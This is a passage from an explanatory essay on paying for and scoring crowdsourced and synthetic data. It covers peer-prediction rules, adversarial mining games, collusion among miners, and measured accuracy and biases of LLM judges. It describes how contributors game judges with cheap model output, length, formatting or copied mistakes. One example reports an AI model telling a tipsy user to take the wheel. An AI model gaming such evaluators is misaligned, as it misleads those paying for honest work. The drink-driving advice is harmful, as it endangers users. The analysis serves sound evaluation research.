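They tested these conditions on two sets of human labels. In the first, crowd workers had marked 3,459 social media comments as hateful, offensive or toxic, with five workers per comment. The second held 10,461 comparisons of two model answers, each rated by two ordinary labellers and two experts. The copied answers came from five models, ranging from GPT-4 to small open models. The strong condition failed because two runs of a model still had something in common after conditioning on a third. The weaker condition generally held when the operator used the same model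 as the copiers. It failed for GPT-4 on the comparisons, where two GPT-4 runs shared 0.256, compared with 0.225 for two human labellers. In that case, a crowd that all copied GPT-4 would outscore an honest one even after the repair.

For the detection test, Zhang and colleagues replaced some of the real workers with simulated cheaters. Some copied a model, some guessed at random, and some gave the most common label 90% of the time. Each kind made up at most a fifth of the crowd. The table shows the chance that a randomly chosen real worker outscores a randomly chosen cheater who copied GPT-4, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. The figures in brackets mark the worst tenth of the trials.

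| Labels | Plain correlated agreement | Conditioned on GPT-4's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 0.84 (0.75) | 0.85 (0.81) |
| Offensive | 0.92 (0.88) | 0.94 (0.91) |
| Toxic | 0.89 (0.83) | 0.91 (0.87) |
| Preference between answers | 0.70 (0.43) | 0.85 (0.77) |

Conditioning helped a little on the comments and a lot on the preferences. It worked on the preferences even though the theoretical condition had failed there, probably because most of a cheater's peers were still honest. An older statistical method, which estimates each worker's error rates, did better in some cases, such as when cheaters copied GPT-3.5 on the preference data, where it reached 0.96 compared with 0.91 for conditioning.

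The operator doesn't need a model answer for every question, since having them for half the questions was enough to beat the plain rule in all but one of the combinations tested. If the operator doesn't know which model the cheaters use, it can compute the score against several candidate models and keep the lowest score.

### What to subtract when the operator ordered model-written data

Zhang and colleagues designed their rule for tasks where human judgment is the standard, and they warn that it could reward the wrong correlations if models far surpass people. But an operator who buys synthetic data is asking for model output. Because the rule subtracts what a good model would produce, contributors would earn nothing for the data they were asked to supply.

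A better baseline is the cheapest output a contributor might pass off as what was ordered. If the order is for labels from a large model with a careful prompt, the operator can run a small model with a bare prompt and group the questions by the small model's answers. Contributors who secretly use that small model then score about zero.

However, contributors who all use the same large model also share its mistakes. Suppose the small model is right 80% of the time and the large one 89%, with independent mistakes. Contributors who submit the large model's answers unchanged agree with each other on every question and score 0.392. A contributor who corrects all of the large model's mistakes agrees with the others less often and scores 0.248, so the rule penalises the best data in the batch even though it catches the cheap substitute.

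The operator could pay a flat fee for running the large model, which a method like TOPLOC can verify, and a separate bonus for agreement between contributors, conditioned on the large model's answers. Under that bonus, unchanged answers score zero, and two contributors who each correct every mistake score 0.2 when the rule pairs them. But a contributor earns no bonus for corrections if all their peers submit the model's answers unchanged.

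All of these schemes need at least two contributors on the same task, which is affordable for labels. But two original dialogues written to the same instructions may have little in common even if both are excellent, so agreement is a poor measure of their quality.

### Peer prediction for free text

The original 2005 rule needs the probability of one report given another, which is hard to estimate for whole paragraphs. Language models routinely compute such probabilities. Lu and colleagues' generative peer prediction puts one person's review into the prompt and measures the probability the model assigns to a second person's review of the same item. The first review's score is the logarithm of that probability. A review that raises an unusual but real flaw scores higher when a peer mentions the same flaw, because it makes that mention more probable.

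A model also assigns a higher probability to a second review if both reviews share a writing style or repeat the paper's abstract. Lu and colleagues therefore had another model rewrite every review in a standard form first. In a second version of the rule, they also put the abstract into the prompt so that repeating it doesn't raise the score. For operators who can't see a model's token probabilities, they offer a cruder method. It splits the peer's review into separate judgments and has a model rate how strongly the first review supports each one, from −3 to 3.

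They proved that careful, honest reviewing is approximately an equilibrium if the model's probabilities are close to the true ones, an assumption they called strong. They tested the rule on reviews from Yelp and from ICLR 2020, a machine-learning conference held before model-written reviews were common. Replacing a human conference review with one by GPT-4 lowered the score by 2.9 on average (standard deviation 20.5). With the abstract in the prompt, the average drop was 5.4 (standard deviation 14.7).

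These averages are statistically reliable over 500 trials, but individual scores are very noisy. If the score changes are roughly normal, as Lu and colleagues found, the GPT-4 review would still outscore the human one about 44% of the time under the basic rule and 36% with the abstract included. The average drop would reach twice its standard error after about 200 reviews under the basic rule, or 30 with the abstract. Contributors who submit hundreds of items would therefore notice the incentive, but the results of someone who submits five would mostly reflect chance.

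GEM, the Generative Estimator for Mutual Information, turns the same idea into a quality measure. Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*, define the score of a text x against a peer's text y as

log Pr(y | x) − log Pr(y),

or how much less surprising y becomes once the model has read x. A variant, GEM-S, puts a synopsis such as the abstract into both terms. An instructor had graded about 180 student reviews of project proposals, and the rank correlation with those grades was 0.43 for GEM, 0.48 for GEM-S and 0.54 for a GPT-4o judge.

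The judge thus agreed best with the instructor on ordinary reviews. The results were different when Xu and colleagues altered conference reviews of 300 papers and measured the change in score, in standard deviations:

| Change to the review | GPT-4o judge | GEM | GEM-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete every other sentence | −1.29 | −0.40 | −0.41 |
| Replace it with one that a model wrote from the abstract alone | +0.72 | −0.19 | −0.57 |
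| Have GPT-4o rephrase it | +0.19 | −0.06 | −0.05 |
| Add fixed, meaningless sentences | +0.11 | −0.06 | −0.07 |

The judge was much better at detecting missing sentences, but it ranked a review by a model that had seen only the abstract above one by a person who had presumably read the paper. For a payment system, this is the most damaging result in the table, because a review of an abstract costs almost nothing to produce.

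The information an operator subtracts can also change how human and LLM reviewers rank. Several large models beat the average human reviewer under GEM and under GEM-S with the abstract. When Xu and colleagues also subtracted the strengths and weaknesses stated by the reviewed paper's authors, human reviewers ranked highest.

They also warn that the peers' texts must contain original human information, a requirement that matters a great deal for synthetic data. If every reviewer submitted GPT-4o's output, GEM might give GPT-4o the highest score, which is the same copying problem in free text.

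### Asking whether two texts share a source

Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, ask a language model a simpler question, whether two responses describe the same source, such as the same news article. Some pairs match and others don't. The score is the share of matched pairs the model recognises, plus the share of mismatched pairs it recognises, minus 1, so getting 90% of the matched pairs and 80% of the mismatched ones right gives 0.7. A vague response that could describe any article scores low because it makes matched and mismatched pairs hard to tell apart. As *Identity-Link IRT for Label-Free LLM Evaluation* (2025) notes, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of participants. Robertson and Koyejo's 30 simulated participants required 870 comparisons for each item.

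Across ten kinds of task, the measure distinguished pairs of faithful responses from pairs containing one bad response with an average accuracy of 0.73 (on the same scale as in the detection table). An LLM judge built on the same model, GPT-4o-mini, averaged 0.66 even with the source text. On peer reviews, the measure scored only 0.54.

Robertson and Koyejo also altered the surface of the texts in four ways, including flipped capitals, padding, and short codes derived from the context. On summaries of Reddit posts, the measure's accuracy stayed between 0.71 and 0.76, while the accuracy of the judge with the source fell to between 0.54 and 0.67. However, all four alterations raised the measure's raw scores by 0.03 to 0.11. This may not matter to an operator who ranks contributors, but one who pays in proportion to the raw score would pay more for padded text.

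The theoretical case for all these measures is the data-processing inequality, which states that reworking a text without consulting the source again can't increase the information it shares with an independent text about that source. In practice, a score only estimates this shared information. If the estimate is never off by more than ε, reworking a text can raise its score by at most 2ε, because the estimate may be up to ε too low for the old version and up to ε too high for the new one. Texts written to confuse the estimator could make ε large.

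The inequality doesn't apply to a contributor who goes back to the source or who can guess what the peers will write. Robertson and Koyejo acknowledge that they did not test a contributor who packs a response with as many source details as possible, useful or not. Such a response would overlap more with everyone else's and could be worse to read. Contributors who run the same model can predict each other's text very well, so their texts aren't independent in the sense the theory requires.

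*Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares the main measures on seven datasets of reviews, summaries and answers to questions. It tests them with six changes that remove information, such as reversing the verdict, and six that try to raise the score without adding any, such as making every claim more extreme. LLM judges again correlated best with human ratings and were again open to manipulation. The most robust measure was a new one that splits the peer's text into single statements and asks a model whether the contributor's text supports each one. It then subtracts the support for statements from an unrelated task. Generic text tends to support both sets of statements equally, so it gains nothing.

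### Generative Adversarial Mining

Contributors can also earn a score by submitting text that passes for someone else's. Quinque, Brady and Cruz (2026) describe such a game in *Generative Adversarial Mining on Decentralized Networks*. Their company, Macrocosmos, designed it for Bittensor. The term "generative adversarial mining" comes from generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones.

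In each round, a validator sets a challenge, and either a miner or a validator, with equal probability, writes the answer. N other miners then guess which of the two wrote it. Each correct guess earns the guesser 1/N of a point, and each wrong guess gives 1/N to the writer. If seven of ten guessers are right, each of those seven gets 0.1 and the writer gets 0.3. A round therefore always distributes one point. When a validator wrote the answer, the network "burns" the validator's share, so nobody receives that money.

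Validators may use more time, tools or information than miners, such as web search and long chains of reasoning. Miners have to produce something that passes for the same work with fewer resources. No one has to write a rubric. Assuming a standard model of how skill decides a contest, Quinque and colleagues calculate that in a market of 256 miners with 100 guessers per round, the correlation between points and skill would be above 0.9 after each miner had written one answer. They report that two Bittensor markets have used the game, one for text and one for detecting artificial images and video.

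### Do cartels fall apart?

Miners could cheat by telling each other which answers they wrote. If a share k of the miners form such a cartel, an answer that none of them wrote has a probability of 1/(2 − k) of coming from a validator, up from 1/2. The cartel then recognises more validator answers and collects points that the network would have burned. But it also mistakes more outsiders' answers for validators' work, and those points go to the outsiders. Quinque and colleagues argue that outsiders end up earning more than members, so members want to leave and no cartel is stable.

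Their formula for the cartel's accuracy mistakenly weights the reliability of "validator" and "miner" guesses by the odds of who wrote the answer, instead of by how often the cartel makes each guess. For a cartel of half the miners, whose classifiers (the models that make the guesses) are right 70% of the time, the formula gives an accuracy of 73% on answers from outside the cartel. If the cartel simply follows its classifiers, its accuracy on those answers is still 70%. The shared information helps only if it changes a guess. With a classifier that gives a plain yes or no, it does so only when the classifier's accuracy is below 1/(2 − k), and the cartel then does best to guess "validator" whenever none of its members wrote the answer.

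The conclusion about outsiders still holds after the correction. Suppose a cartel contains 20% of the miners, classifiers are right 52% of the time, and a correct guess is worth 1. By always guessing "validator", a member gains 0.48 on the half of answers that validators wrote and loses 0.52 on the 40% that outsiders wrote, for a net gain of 0.24 − 0.208 = 0.032 per guess. The 0.208 goes to the outsiders, and there are four of them for every member, so each gains 0.052. In a large market, a member would therefore do better to leave while the others continue.

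But this reasoning assumes that each member of the cartel has a different owner. If one person runs all the accounts, there are no independent members who could leave. In this example, a miner earns 0.76 per guess without a cartel, including income from writing answers. In the cartel, each of the owner's accounts earns 0.032 more, or about 4%, and it makes no difference to the owner that strangers gain more.

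The advantage of leaving the cartel also shrinks as the game succeeds in making miners' answers resemble validators'. When the two are indistinguishable, classifiers are right only half the time, and members of the 20% cartel gain the same 0.05 per guess as outsiders.

The argument also depends on pay being proportional to points. An owner can have all of its accounts guess wrongly whenever one favoured account wrote the answer, which moves points to that account without changing the group's total. The owner gains nothing from this under proportional pay, but would earn more under a softmax or winner-takes-most rule. The analysis also assumes that validators are honest. A dishonest validator could give a few miners perfect accuracy by telling them which answers were its own.

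### Paying for resemblance

Even without collusion, the game rewards miners for resembling the validator, which amounts to rewarding quality only if the validator's output is good. If the validator's workflow often gets dates wrong, a miner loses points for giving the right dates, because they make its answers easier to tell apart from the validator's, and gains points by learning to make the same mistakes. Miners also gain points by copying harmless habits, such as always ending with a short list, and may find these easier to copy than careful research.

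The game therefore suits an operator who already has an expensive way to produce good answers and wants a cheaper one. Quinque and colleagues say the valuable product in the text market was the miners' efficient workflow, and the answers were a means of finding it. The game has the wrong target for an operator who wants data better than its own system can produce. It also requires validators to write half of all the answers with the expensive method.

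## How accurate LLM judges are on ordinary submissions

The earlier audit example assumed a judge that passes 96% of honest work and 75% of junk. Researchers have measured similar rates on a real task, with submissions not written to fool a judge. Most studies report only how often the judge agrees with people, which makes the judge look better.

### Why raw agreement misleads

The best-known result, recounted in *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026), is Zheng and colleagues' 2023 finding that GPT-4 agreed with human evaluators more than 80% of the time, about as often as two human evaluators agreed with each other. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) reviews that study and later ones, and concludes that well-prompted judges match or exceed the level of agreement among people in subjective domains.

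But raw agreement depends heavily on the share of submissions that are good. Suppose 92.5% are good. A judge that accepts everything agrees with the experts 92.5% of the time. A judge that accepts 96% of the good submissions and rejects 25% of the bad ones agrees with them only 90.7% of the time, so it scores lower even though it catches some bad submissions and the first judge catches none.

Chance-corrected measures deal with this. The most common is Cohen's kappa,

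κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement to expect if both raters kept their overall acceptance rates but gave their verdicts independently. The second judge in the example accepts 94.4% of all items and the experts accept 92.5%, so p_e is 0.944 × 0.925 + 0.056 × 0.075 = 0.878, and κ is 0.24. The judge that accepts everything gets a κ of 0. Google recommends chance-corrected measures for this reason, according to Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*.

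Kappa also depends on the share of bad items. The same judge has a kappa of 0.27 if 20% of the items are bad and 0.18 if 60% are. An operator learns more from separate figures for the share of good items the judge accepts and the share of bad items it accepts (the false acceptance rate).

The test set can also be flawed. Wu, Zeng and colleagues examined their own pilot set of 250 pairs of visual designs in *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* (2026). The experts' preferred design came first so often that always picking the first one scored 0.956. Picking by a telltale word in the filenames scored 0.912.

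Human labels are also an unreliable standard. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, looked at how researchers use SummEval, a popular set of human ratings of summaries. The original raters compared five summaries at a time on a scale from 1 to 5. Later studies asked language models to rate one summary alone or compare two, used other scales, and sometimes defined fluency differently or not at all, so a high correlation with the human ratings is hard to interpret. Pooling the human ratings also hides how much the raters disagreed. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, therefore group the items by how much the human raters agreed and compare the judge with a held-out human rater within each group.

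*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turns this kind of comparison into a yes-or-no test of whether a model can replace human labellers. At least three people and the model label the same 50 to 100 items. The test leaves out one person at a time and compares how closely that person and the model match the rest of the group. The model gets a small allowance for being cheaper, and it passes if a statistical test shows that, with this allowance, it does at least as well as at least half of the people. The paper also reports the average advantage probability, which is the chance that the model's label is at least as good as that of a randomly chosen person.

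Calderon and colleagues tried six models and four prompting techniques on ten datasets. On nine of the ten, at least one model passed with at least one technique. This is encouraging, but with up to 24 combinations per dataset, it was not a demanding standard. Adding worked examples to the prompt generally helped, while asking for step-by-step reasoning or combining several answers brought no similar benefit. The basic test works poorly when bad items are rare, because a judge that accepts everything will then match the majority about as often as a person does. Calderon and colleagues offer a modified version for imbalanced labels.

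### Fourteen judges of programming feedback

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) measured the two acceptance rates separately. In the study, 14 language models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, and each model then judged all the feedback. Human experts labelled every comment from six of the models. A comment was invalid if it suggested something wrong or referred to code that wasn't in the student's program. About 7.5% of the comments were invalid.

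Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but caught less than 25% of the invalid ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid comments (53.5%) but accepted the fewest valid ones (83.8%). A high rank in public head-to-head votes between chatbots did not predict good judging. In 9.7% of cases, the judge gave no usable verdict because its output had missing or mismatched fields.

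These models date from 2025 or earlier and judged only one kind of text, so a current model on another task may do much better. But the task resembles crowdsourced synthetic data in the ways that matter most: many different answers can be right, no program can check them, and most of the wrong ones look plausible.

### Majority votes, vetoes and regression

Jain and colleagues used 14 LLM judges to estimate what share of each model's feedback comments were valid. The worst judge's estimate for one model was off by 17.6 percentage points. A majority vote of all 14 judges reduced the largest error to 14.8 points, and to 4.8 points after the team repaired most of the unusable verdicts.

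They then tried a rule that counts a comment as invalid if at least four of the 14 judges object to it. The largest error fell to 2.8 points, and the rule worked almost as well without the repairs. However, they needed human labels to choose the threshold of four.

The 2.8 is an error in an overall share. The veto improved the sorting of individual comments much less. It caught 30.9% of invalid comments, compared with 19.2% for the majority vote, and accepted 95.5% of valid ones. An operator who paid for each item that passed the veto would still pay for 69% of the invalid ones.

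Regression went further by modelling the judges' mistakes. If a share g of a generator's comments is valid, and a judge accepts valid comments at rate v⁺ and rejects invalid ones at rate v⁻, the judge should accept a share

P = g × v⁺ + (1 − g) × (1 − v⁻).

With 14 generators and 14 judges, there are 196 observed values of P and 42 unknowns: one g for each generator and two rates for each judge. Jain and colleagues anchored the estimates with human labels for five generators, and the largest error fell to 1.2 points.

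The equation also shows how delicate the correction is for a lenient judge. Solving it for g gives

g = (P − (1 − v⁻)) / (v⁺ + v⁻ − 1).

With v⁺ at 0.96 and v⁻ at 0.25, the denominator is only 0.21, so an error of one percentage point in P causes an error of almost five points in g. A small error in v⁻ can shift g by a similar amount. If the judge catches 30% of bad items but the operator believes it catches 25%, a contributor whose work is 80% good will be estimated at 75%.

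The method assumes that a judge is equally reliable on every generator's output. This held well enough when the models all wrote the same kind of feedback. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also builds the judge's two error rates into the estimate but allows them to differ between regions of the output space, which would suit an operator whose contributors send very different kinds of text. With either method, an operator can estimate that about a fifth of a contributor's items are bad but can't identify which ones.

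### What reaches the data pool

Suppose a judge accepts 96% of good submissions and 75% of bad ones. If 20 of every 100 submissions are bad, it accepts 76.8 good submissions and 15 bad ones, so about 16% of the accepted pool is bad. If 60 of every 100 are bad, it accepts 38.4 good submissions and 45 bad ones, so about 54% of the accepted pool is bad.

Filtering with a judge multiplies the ratio of bad items to good ones by the judge's false acceptance rate divided by its acceptance rate for good work, here 0.75/0.96 = 0.78. The ratio therefore falls by about a fifth, whatever the starting mix. The table applies the same calculation to the other rates that Jain and colleagues measured.

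| Judge | Good items accepted | Bad items accepted | Bad share of pool, from 20% | Bad share of pool, from 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical single judge | 96% | 75% | 16.3% | 54.0% |
| Veto by four of 14 judges | 95.5% | 69.1% | 15.3% | 52.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro alone | 83.8% | 46.5% | 12.2% | 45.4% |

The strict single judge produces a cleaner pool than the panel of 14, with one-fourteenth as many calls. But it rejects about one in six good items, which hurts honest contributors.

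Suppose a judge accepts 96% of good items. To keep bad items to 5% of what it accepts, it would have to reject 80% of them if a fifth of submissions are bad, and 97% if three fifths are. The quality of the accepted data therefore depends more on what contributors submit than on any realistic improvement in the judge.

### Length, order, formatting and family

Some of a judge's mistakes depend on features of the text that have little to do with its quality. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tests 12 such biases by adding a distracting feature to a text and measuring how susceptible the judge is. GPT-3.5-Turbo, now a very old model, had susceptibility scores of 66.0 for length, 52.8 for the position of an answer, 41.1 for "beauty" (attractive presentation) and 35.2 overall. Newer and stronger judges were also susceptible, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was highly susceptible to several of the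 biases.

*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) measures order bias by the share of verdicts that stay the same when the two items swap places. It proposes two prompt-based remedies that need no training. One warns the judge about a particular bias, so it can only cover biases the operator already knows about. The other has the judge look for bias in its first verdict and then decide again.

Formatting can also affect scores for other qualities. Lagonsin reports that Google's guidance calls this a halo effect and recommends a separate evaluator for each criterion. Chehbouni and colleagues cite evidence that language models often conflate criteria such as fluency and relevance, and score by a definition other than the one in the prompt. Both findings support the earlier concern that one trick can raise the score on every criterion of a rubric.

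*A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) describes self-enhancement bias, in which a model prefers answers it wrote itself. Google's guidance also warns of bias toward answers from models in the same family. Where contributors may choose their own model, those who happen to use one from the judge's family would earn more for equal work.

The preference does not show up everywhere. *Magis-Bench* (2026) had four models grade answers to examinations for Brazilian judges. The Claude 4.5 Opus judge scored two Gemini models above itself. It put Gemini 3 Pro 0.45 points ahead of Claude 4.5 Opus on average, and the Gemini 3 Pro judge put the gap at 0.46, so neither visibly favoured itself. The Claude judge put Gemini 3 Flash 0.22 points ahead of Claude 4.5 Opus and the Gemini judge put it 0.32 ahead, a slight difference in the direction that family preference would predict. The LLM judges used official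 marking schemes, which leave less room for subjective scoring.

### Longer rule lists make judges more lenient

Operators often respond to bad data by adding rules to the judge's prompt. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues found in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Princeton University, November 2026) that this can make the judge more lenient about the rules it already had.

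Six judge models checked 500 exchanges between a user and an AI model against 57 simplified rules from the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. Each judge checked every exchange against each rule separately, and then against the whole list at once. Breaking any one rule counts as breaking the list, so the two procedures should agree.

The judges' verdicts often changed when they were given several rules together instead of one at a time. The verdicts conflicted in roughly 10–30% of the exchanges with two rules, depending on the judge, and in 40–80% with all 57. In one exchange, a user who felt "a bit buzzed" asked whether to take the wheel from a drunker driver, and the AI model answered yes. Liao and colleagues report that the judge GPT-OSS-120B labelled this answer a breach of the rule against encouraging illicit behaviour when given that rule alone,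 but described it as encouraging safe behaviour when given all 57 rules.

Part of the growth with list length would occur even without a change in leniency. If each separate check raised a false alarm 1% of the time, independently of the others, 57 checks would raise at least one in 44% of clean exchanges. But Liao and colleagues also compared the verdicts rule by rule and found a statistically significant shift in 65% to 79% of the rules, depending on the judge. Almost all the shifts were towards leniency. Many of the largest were in rules of style, such as "Be creative", but some rules about preventing harm also shifted.

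When the judges had to record a verdict on every rule before giving an overall one, the overall verdict almost always followed from the individual verdicts, so they weren't losing track of their own findings. They interpreted individual rules differently when judging them together than alone. The study doesn't establish which interpretation is right, because it had no correct answers to compare against. Reading the rules together could be legitimate, since lawyers also interpret one clause in light of the others.

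Making the judge go through the rules one by one reduced the conflict for three of the six models and increased it for two, including Claude Haiku 5.5. Training a judge to match its own single-rule verdicts helped, as did automatically rewriting the rules to spell out how they interact. Without one of these fixes, an operator who merges ten short checks into one long prompt to save money should expect a higher false acceptance rate and measure it again after every change to the checks.

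### Judging research proposals

Submissions are hardest to score when experts disagree about them. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton tested whether models can pick the better of two AI safety research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6.

Experienced researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Discussion and a filter for strong confidence raised estimated agreement between researchers from 53% to 68%. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs with an estimated human agreement of 77%.

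The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs. Almost all of the models were statistically close to the 50% expected from guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, even though both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

With 92 pairs, each model's figure has a margin of error of about plus or minus ten points, so the ranking of models means little. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different prompts. There is some evidence that when proposals answer the same prompt, models give too much weight to how directly each one answers it. A LessWrong commenter on *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. A paid market would give them even less, since an operator who wants cheap scoring will not pay for an hour of research on each item.

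These pairs were clear-cut and chosen after discussion, but ranking by a researcher's scores would still have put the other proposal first almost a quarter of the time. When experts differ this much, a single expert's audit is weak grounds for a fine.

### Errors that average out and errors that do not

Chehbouni and colleagues borrow a distinction from the social sciences between random error, which varies when someone repeats a measurement, and systematic error, which stays the same. LLM judges make both. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), the judge had between a 20% and 80% chance of preferring a given item in 43% of the pairs, so a second run could easily reverse the verdict.

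Random error hardly matters when measuring the average quality of a large dataset. If scores are typically off by one point and the errors are independent, the average over a million items is off by about 0.001. But averaging does not reduce a systematic error, such as a bias of 0.3 points towards long answers.

Both kinds of error matter to a contributor, because pay often depends on a few items. If a judge accepts 96% of good items and 75% of bad ones, a contributor who sends ten good items has a 34% chance of at least one rejection, and one who sends ten bad items has a 24% chance of getting nine or more accepted. If each sends 100 items, the expected numbers accepted are 96 and 75, and luck will almost never close that gap. A judge that is poor on single items can therefore still tell careful contributors from careless ones if each sends enough work.

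That works only if the errors on one contributor's items are independent. If all 100 bad items come from one model in one confident style, and the judge accepts that style 95% of the time, the careless contributor scores almost as well as the careful one. Judging more items from the same source will not reveal the difference.

Fine scales also add false precision. ELITR-Bench, a 2024 study described in *Conversation-as-Data RAG*, had GPT-4 score answers from 1 to 10 and compared the results with human scores. The GPT-4 scores distinguished only three levels of quality, roughly 1–2, 3–5 and 6–10. On that evidence, a 10 doesn't indicate a better answer than a 6, but it earns 55 times as much under the softmax rule with temperature 0.1 from the earlier payout example.

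### Judges that share mistakes

A panel of different models reduces bias only to the extent that the models make different mistakes. In the data from Jain and colleagues, the judges' mistakes overlapped. If each of 14 judges independently caught a quarter of the bad comments, at least half of them would flag only about 4% of those comments together. The majority vote caught 19.2%, so the judges tended to catch the same comments and, since most caught few overall, to miss the same ones too.

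*TIGER* (2026), which trains models to imitate the tastes of particular researchers, collected ratings of research ideas from three language models and two doctoral researchers. It then trained a separate scorer on each rater's labels, starting from the same base model. Scorers trained on one language model's ratings predicted another language model's preferences 76–91% of the time, but predicted the researchers' preferences only 46–67% of the time. The scorer trained on Claude Haiku's ratings predicted Gemini 3.7's preferences almost as well as the scorer trained on Gemini's own ratings did (91.3% and 91.9%). The two researchers were closer to each other than to any of the models, with the scorer trained on either one's ratings predicting the other's preferences about 75% of the time.

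Two researchers are a very small sample of human taste, but Trehan and Chopra (2026) found something similar in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*. When asked to choose the next step for a research project, models shared some preferences that differed from the human authors' choices. Neither study establishes that the human choices were better. But an operator who wants data that people would value can't treat agreement among five models as five independent opinions.

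Panels of LLM judges have shown only a modest measured benefit over single judges. In *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025), a system that picks a jury of models for each item scored 0.48 on judging whether answers were complete, while the best single judge scored 0.46. On judging whether answers were grounded in their sources, the system scored 0.54 and the best single judge scored 0.56.

Disagreement within a panel can still help an operator decide which submissions a human should review. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) had four models from different companies judge the same 300 conversations. Pairs of judges disagreed on 10–22% of them, mostly where the behaviour was ambiguous. An operator could have experts audit only the submissions that split the judges, plus a random sample of the unanimous ones to catch shared mistakes.

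### How much human labelling a judge can save

An operator can correct a biased judge's estimate of how much of a pool is good by having experts label a small random sample. The judge scores the whole pool, and the operator subtracts its average error on the sample. If the judge accepts 91.8% of the pool, and its acceptance rate on the sample is 11.8 percentage points higher than the experts', the corrected estimate is that 80% of the pool is good. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference.

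Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how many expert labels this can save. They prove that, even with unlimited free verdicts from the judge, n expert labels are worth at most

n / (1 − ρ²)

labels, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts'. No other unbiased method that uses the same random samples does better. They also prove that ρ² can't exceed one half if the judge agrees with the experts less often than the evaluated model succeeds at its task (as long as it agrees at least half the time). In that situation, a judge can at best double the value of each expert label.

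Roughly speaking, the judge's mistakes are then at least as common as the failures the operator is trying to count. Estimating the correction for those mistakes takes about as many expert labels as counting the failures directly.

A lenient judge falls far short of that limit. With the rates of 96% and 75% and a pool that is 20% bad, ρ² is 0.094, so 100 expert labels plus any number of judge verdicts give about the same precision as 110 expert labels. With 7.5% bad, the equivalent is 106. In the 20% pool, subtracting the judge's average error is slightly less precise than ignoring the judge. The operator gets the equivalent of 10% more expert labels only by giving the judge's verdicts a small weight.

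Dorner and colleagues show that even a judge with 90% agreement can overrate one model by ten points and underrate another by ten, so it could rank the two in the wrong order unless their true scores differ by more than 20 points. In a data market, the two models would be two contributors. In tests on multiple-choice questions and chatbot comparisons, using a judge reduced the number of ground-truth labels needed by less than half, except when a leading model judged a much weaker one.

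The proof's limit of two does not always apply. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model it evaluates, the limit rises to four. Judging may also be much easier than the task itself, for example when the judge has a reference answer. The limit applies to estimates of an average, and it assumes that the operator knows nothing in advance about how the judge's errors vary between models. Jain and colleagues could estimate the quality of a new generator without any new labels because they assumed that each judge's error rates stay the same. The saving depends on that assumption, which an operator can't check for a new contributor without paying for labels.

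Operators who need only the best few items can also save money with the method in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, which combines a bias correction with a rule for choosing which pairs to compare next. With 120 comparisons, a cheap judge found 50% of the true top items without the correction, 61% with it, and 82% with both the correction and the rule. A leading model found all of them for about 42 cents, so at that scale it may be simpler to pay for the better judge.

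### Where judges have worked

In *Magis-Bench*, a favourable case, four judges ranked 23 models almost identically on 74 examination questions with official marking schemes. Kendall's W, which measures agreement between rankings and has a maximum of 1, was 0.984. The models' average scores ranged from about 7 to below 2.4, which made them much easier to rank than contributors of similar skill would be. Each judge cost between $4.43 and $5.91 per model.

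The judges' scores matched less closely than their rankings. GPT-5.1 gave the top model 6.45, while Gemini 3 Pro gave it 7.43. A contest that pays by rank could use either judge with much the same result. But if payment required a score of at least 7, the same work would earn the full fee with Gemini 3 Pro as judge and nothing with GPT-5.1.

*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes the most detailed success, at MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for teachers and pupils and runs LLM judges every day. The judges look for failures in the output, such as false claims or answers that do the pupil's homework. They had been too strict, whereas Jain and colleagues found judges too lenient. Over six months, MagicSchool's judges had flagged 140,000 failures in 2.5 million evaluations, and a second model failed to confirm 94% of them. In one case, a vendor's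 upgrade to a judge model cut the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in a day, although the product had not got worse.

The team made three changes to 21 judges, each of which looks for one kind of failure. It chose a suitable model for each judge. It rewrote the rubrics to count only clear and material failures, often replacing checklists on which any one criterion could trigger a failure. It also ran most of the judges several times, up to five, and flagged an item only if every run failed it. The share of flags that were correct rose from 0.6% (24 of 4,002) to 49% (43 of 88).

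That figure doesn't measure how many failures the judges missed. To guard against judges being too lenient, the team wrote 570 severe failures, and the new judges caught all of them. But the team deliberately made these cases unambiguous and tested some judges on only 12. Catching 12 out of 12 is statistically compatible with a true catch rate as low as 73.5%. Another five judges did not reach the precision the team wanted.

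The improvement required a lot of human work. Two data scientists and two senior engineers built or reviewed the judges, and people checked every severe case. The team read individual examples and rejected some settings that scored well but used a rubric they could not defend. The team also monitored a stable product, while a data market receives whatever its contributors send.

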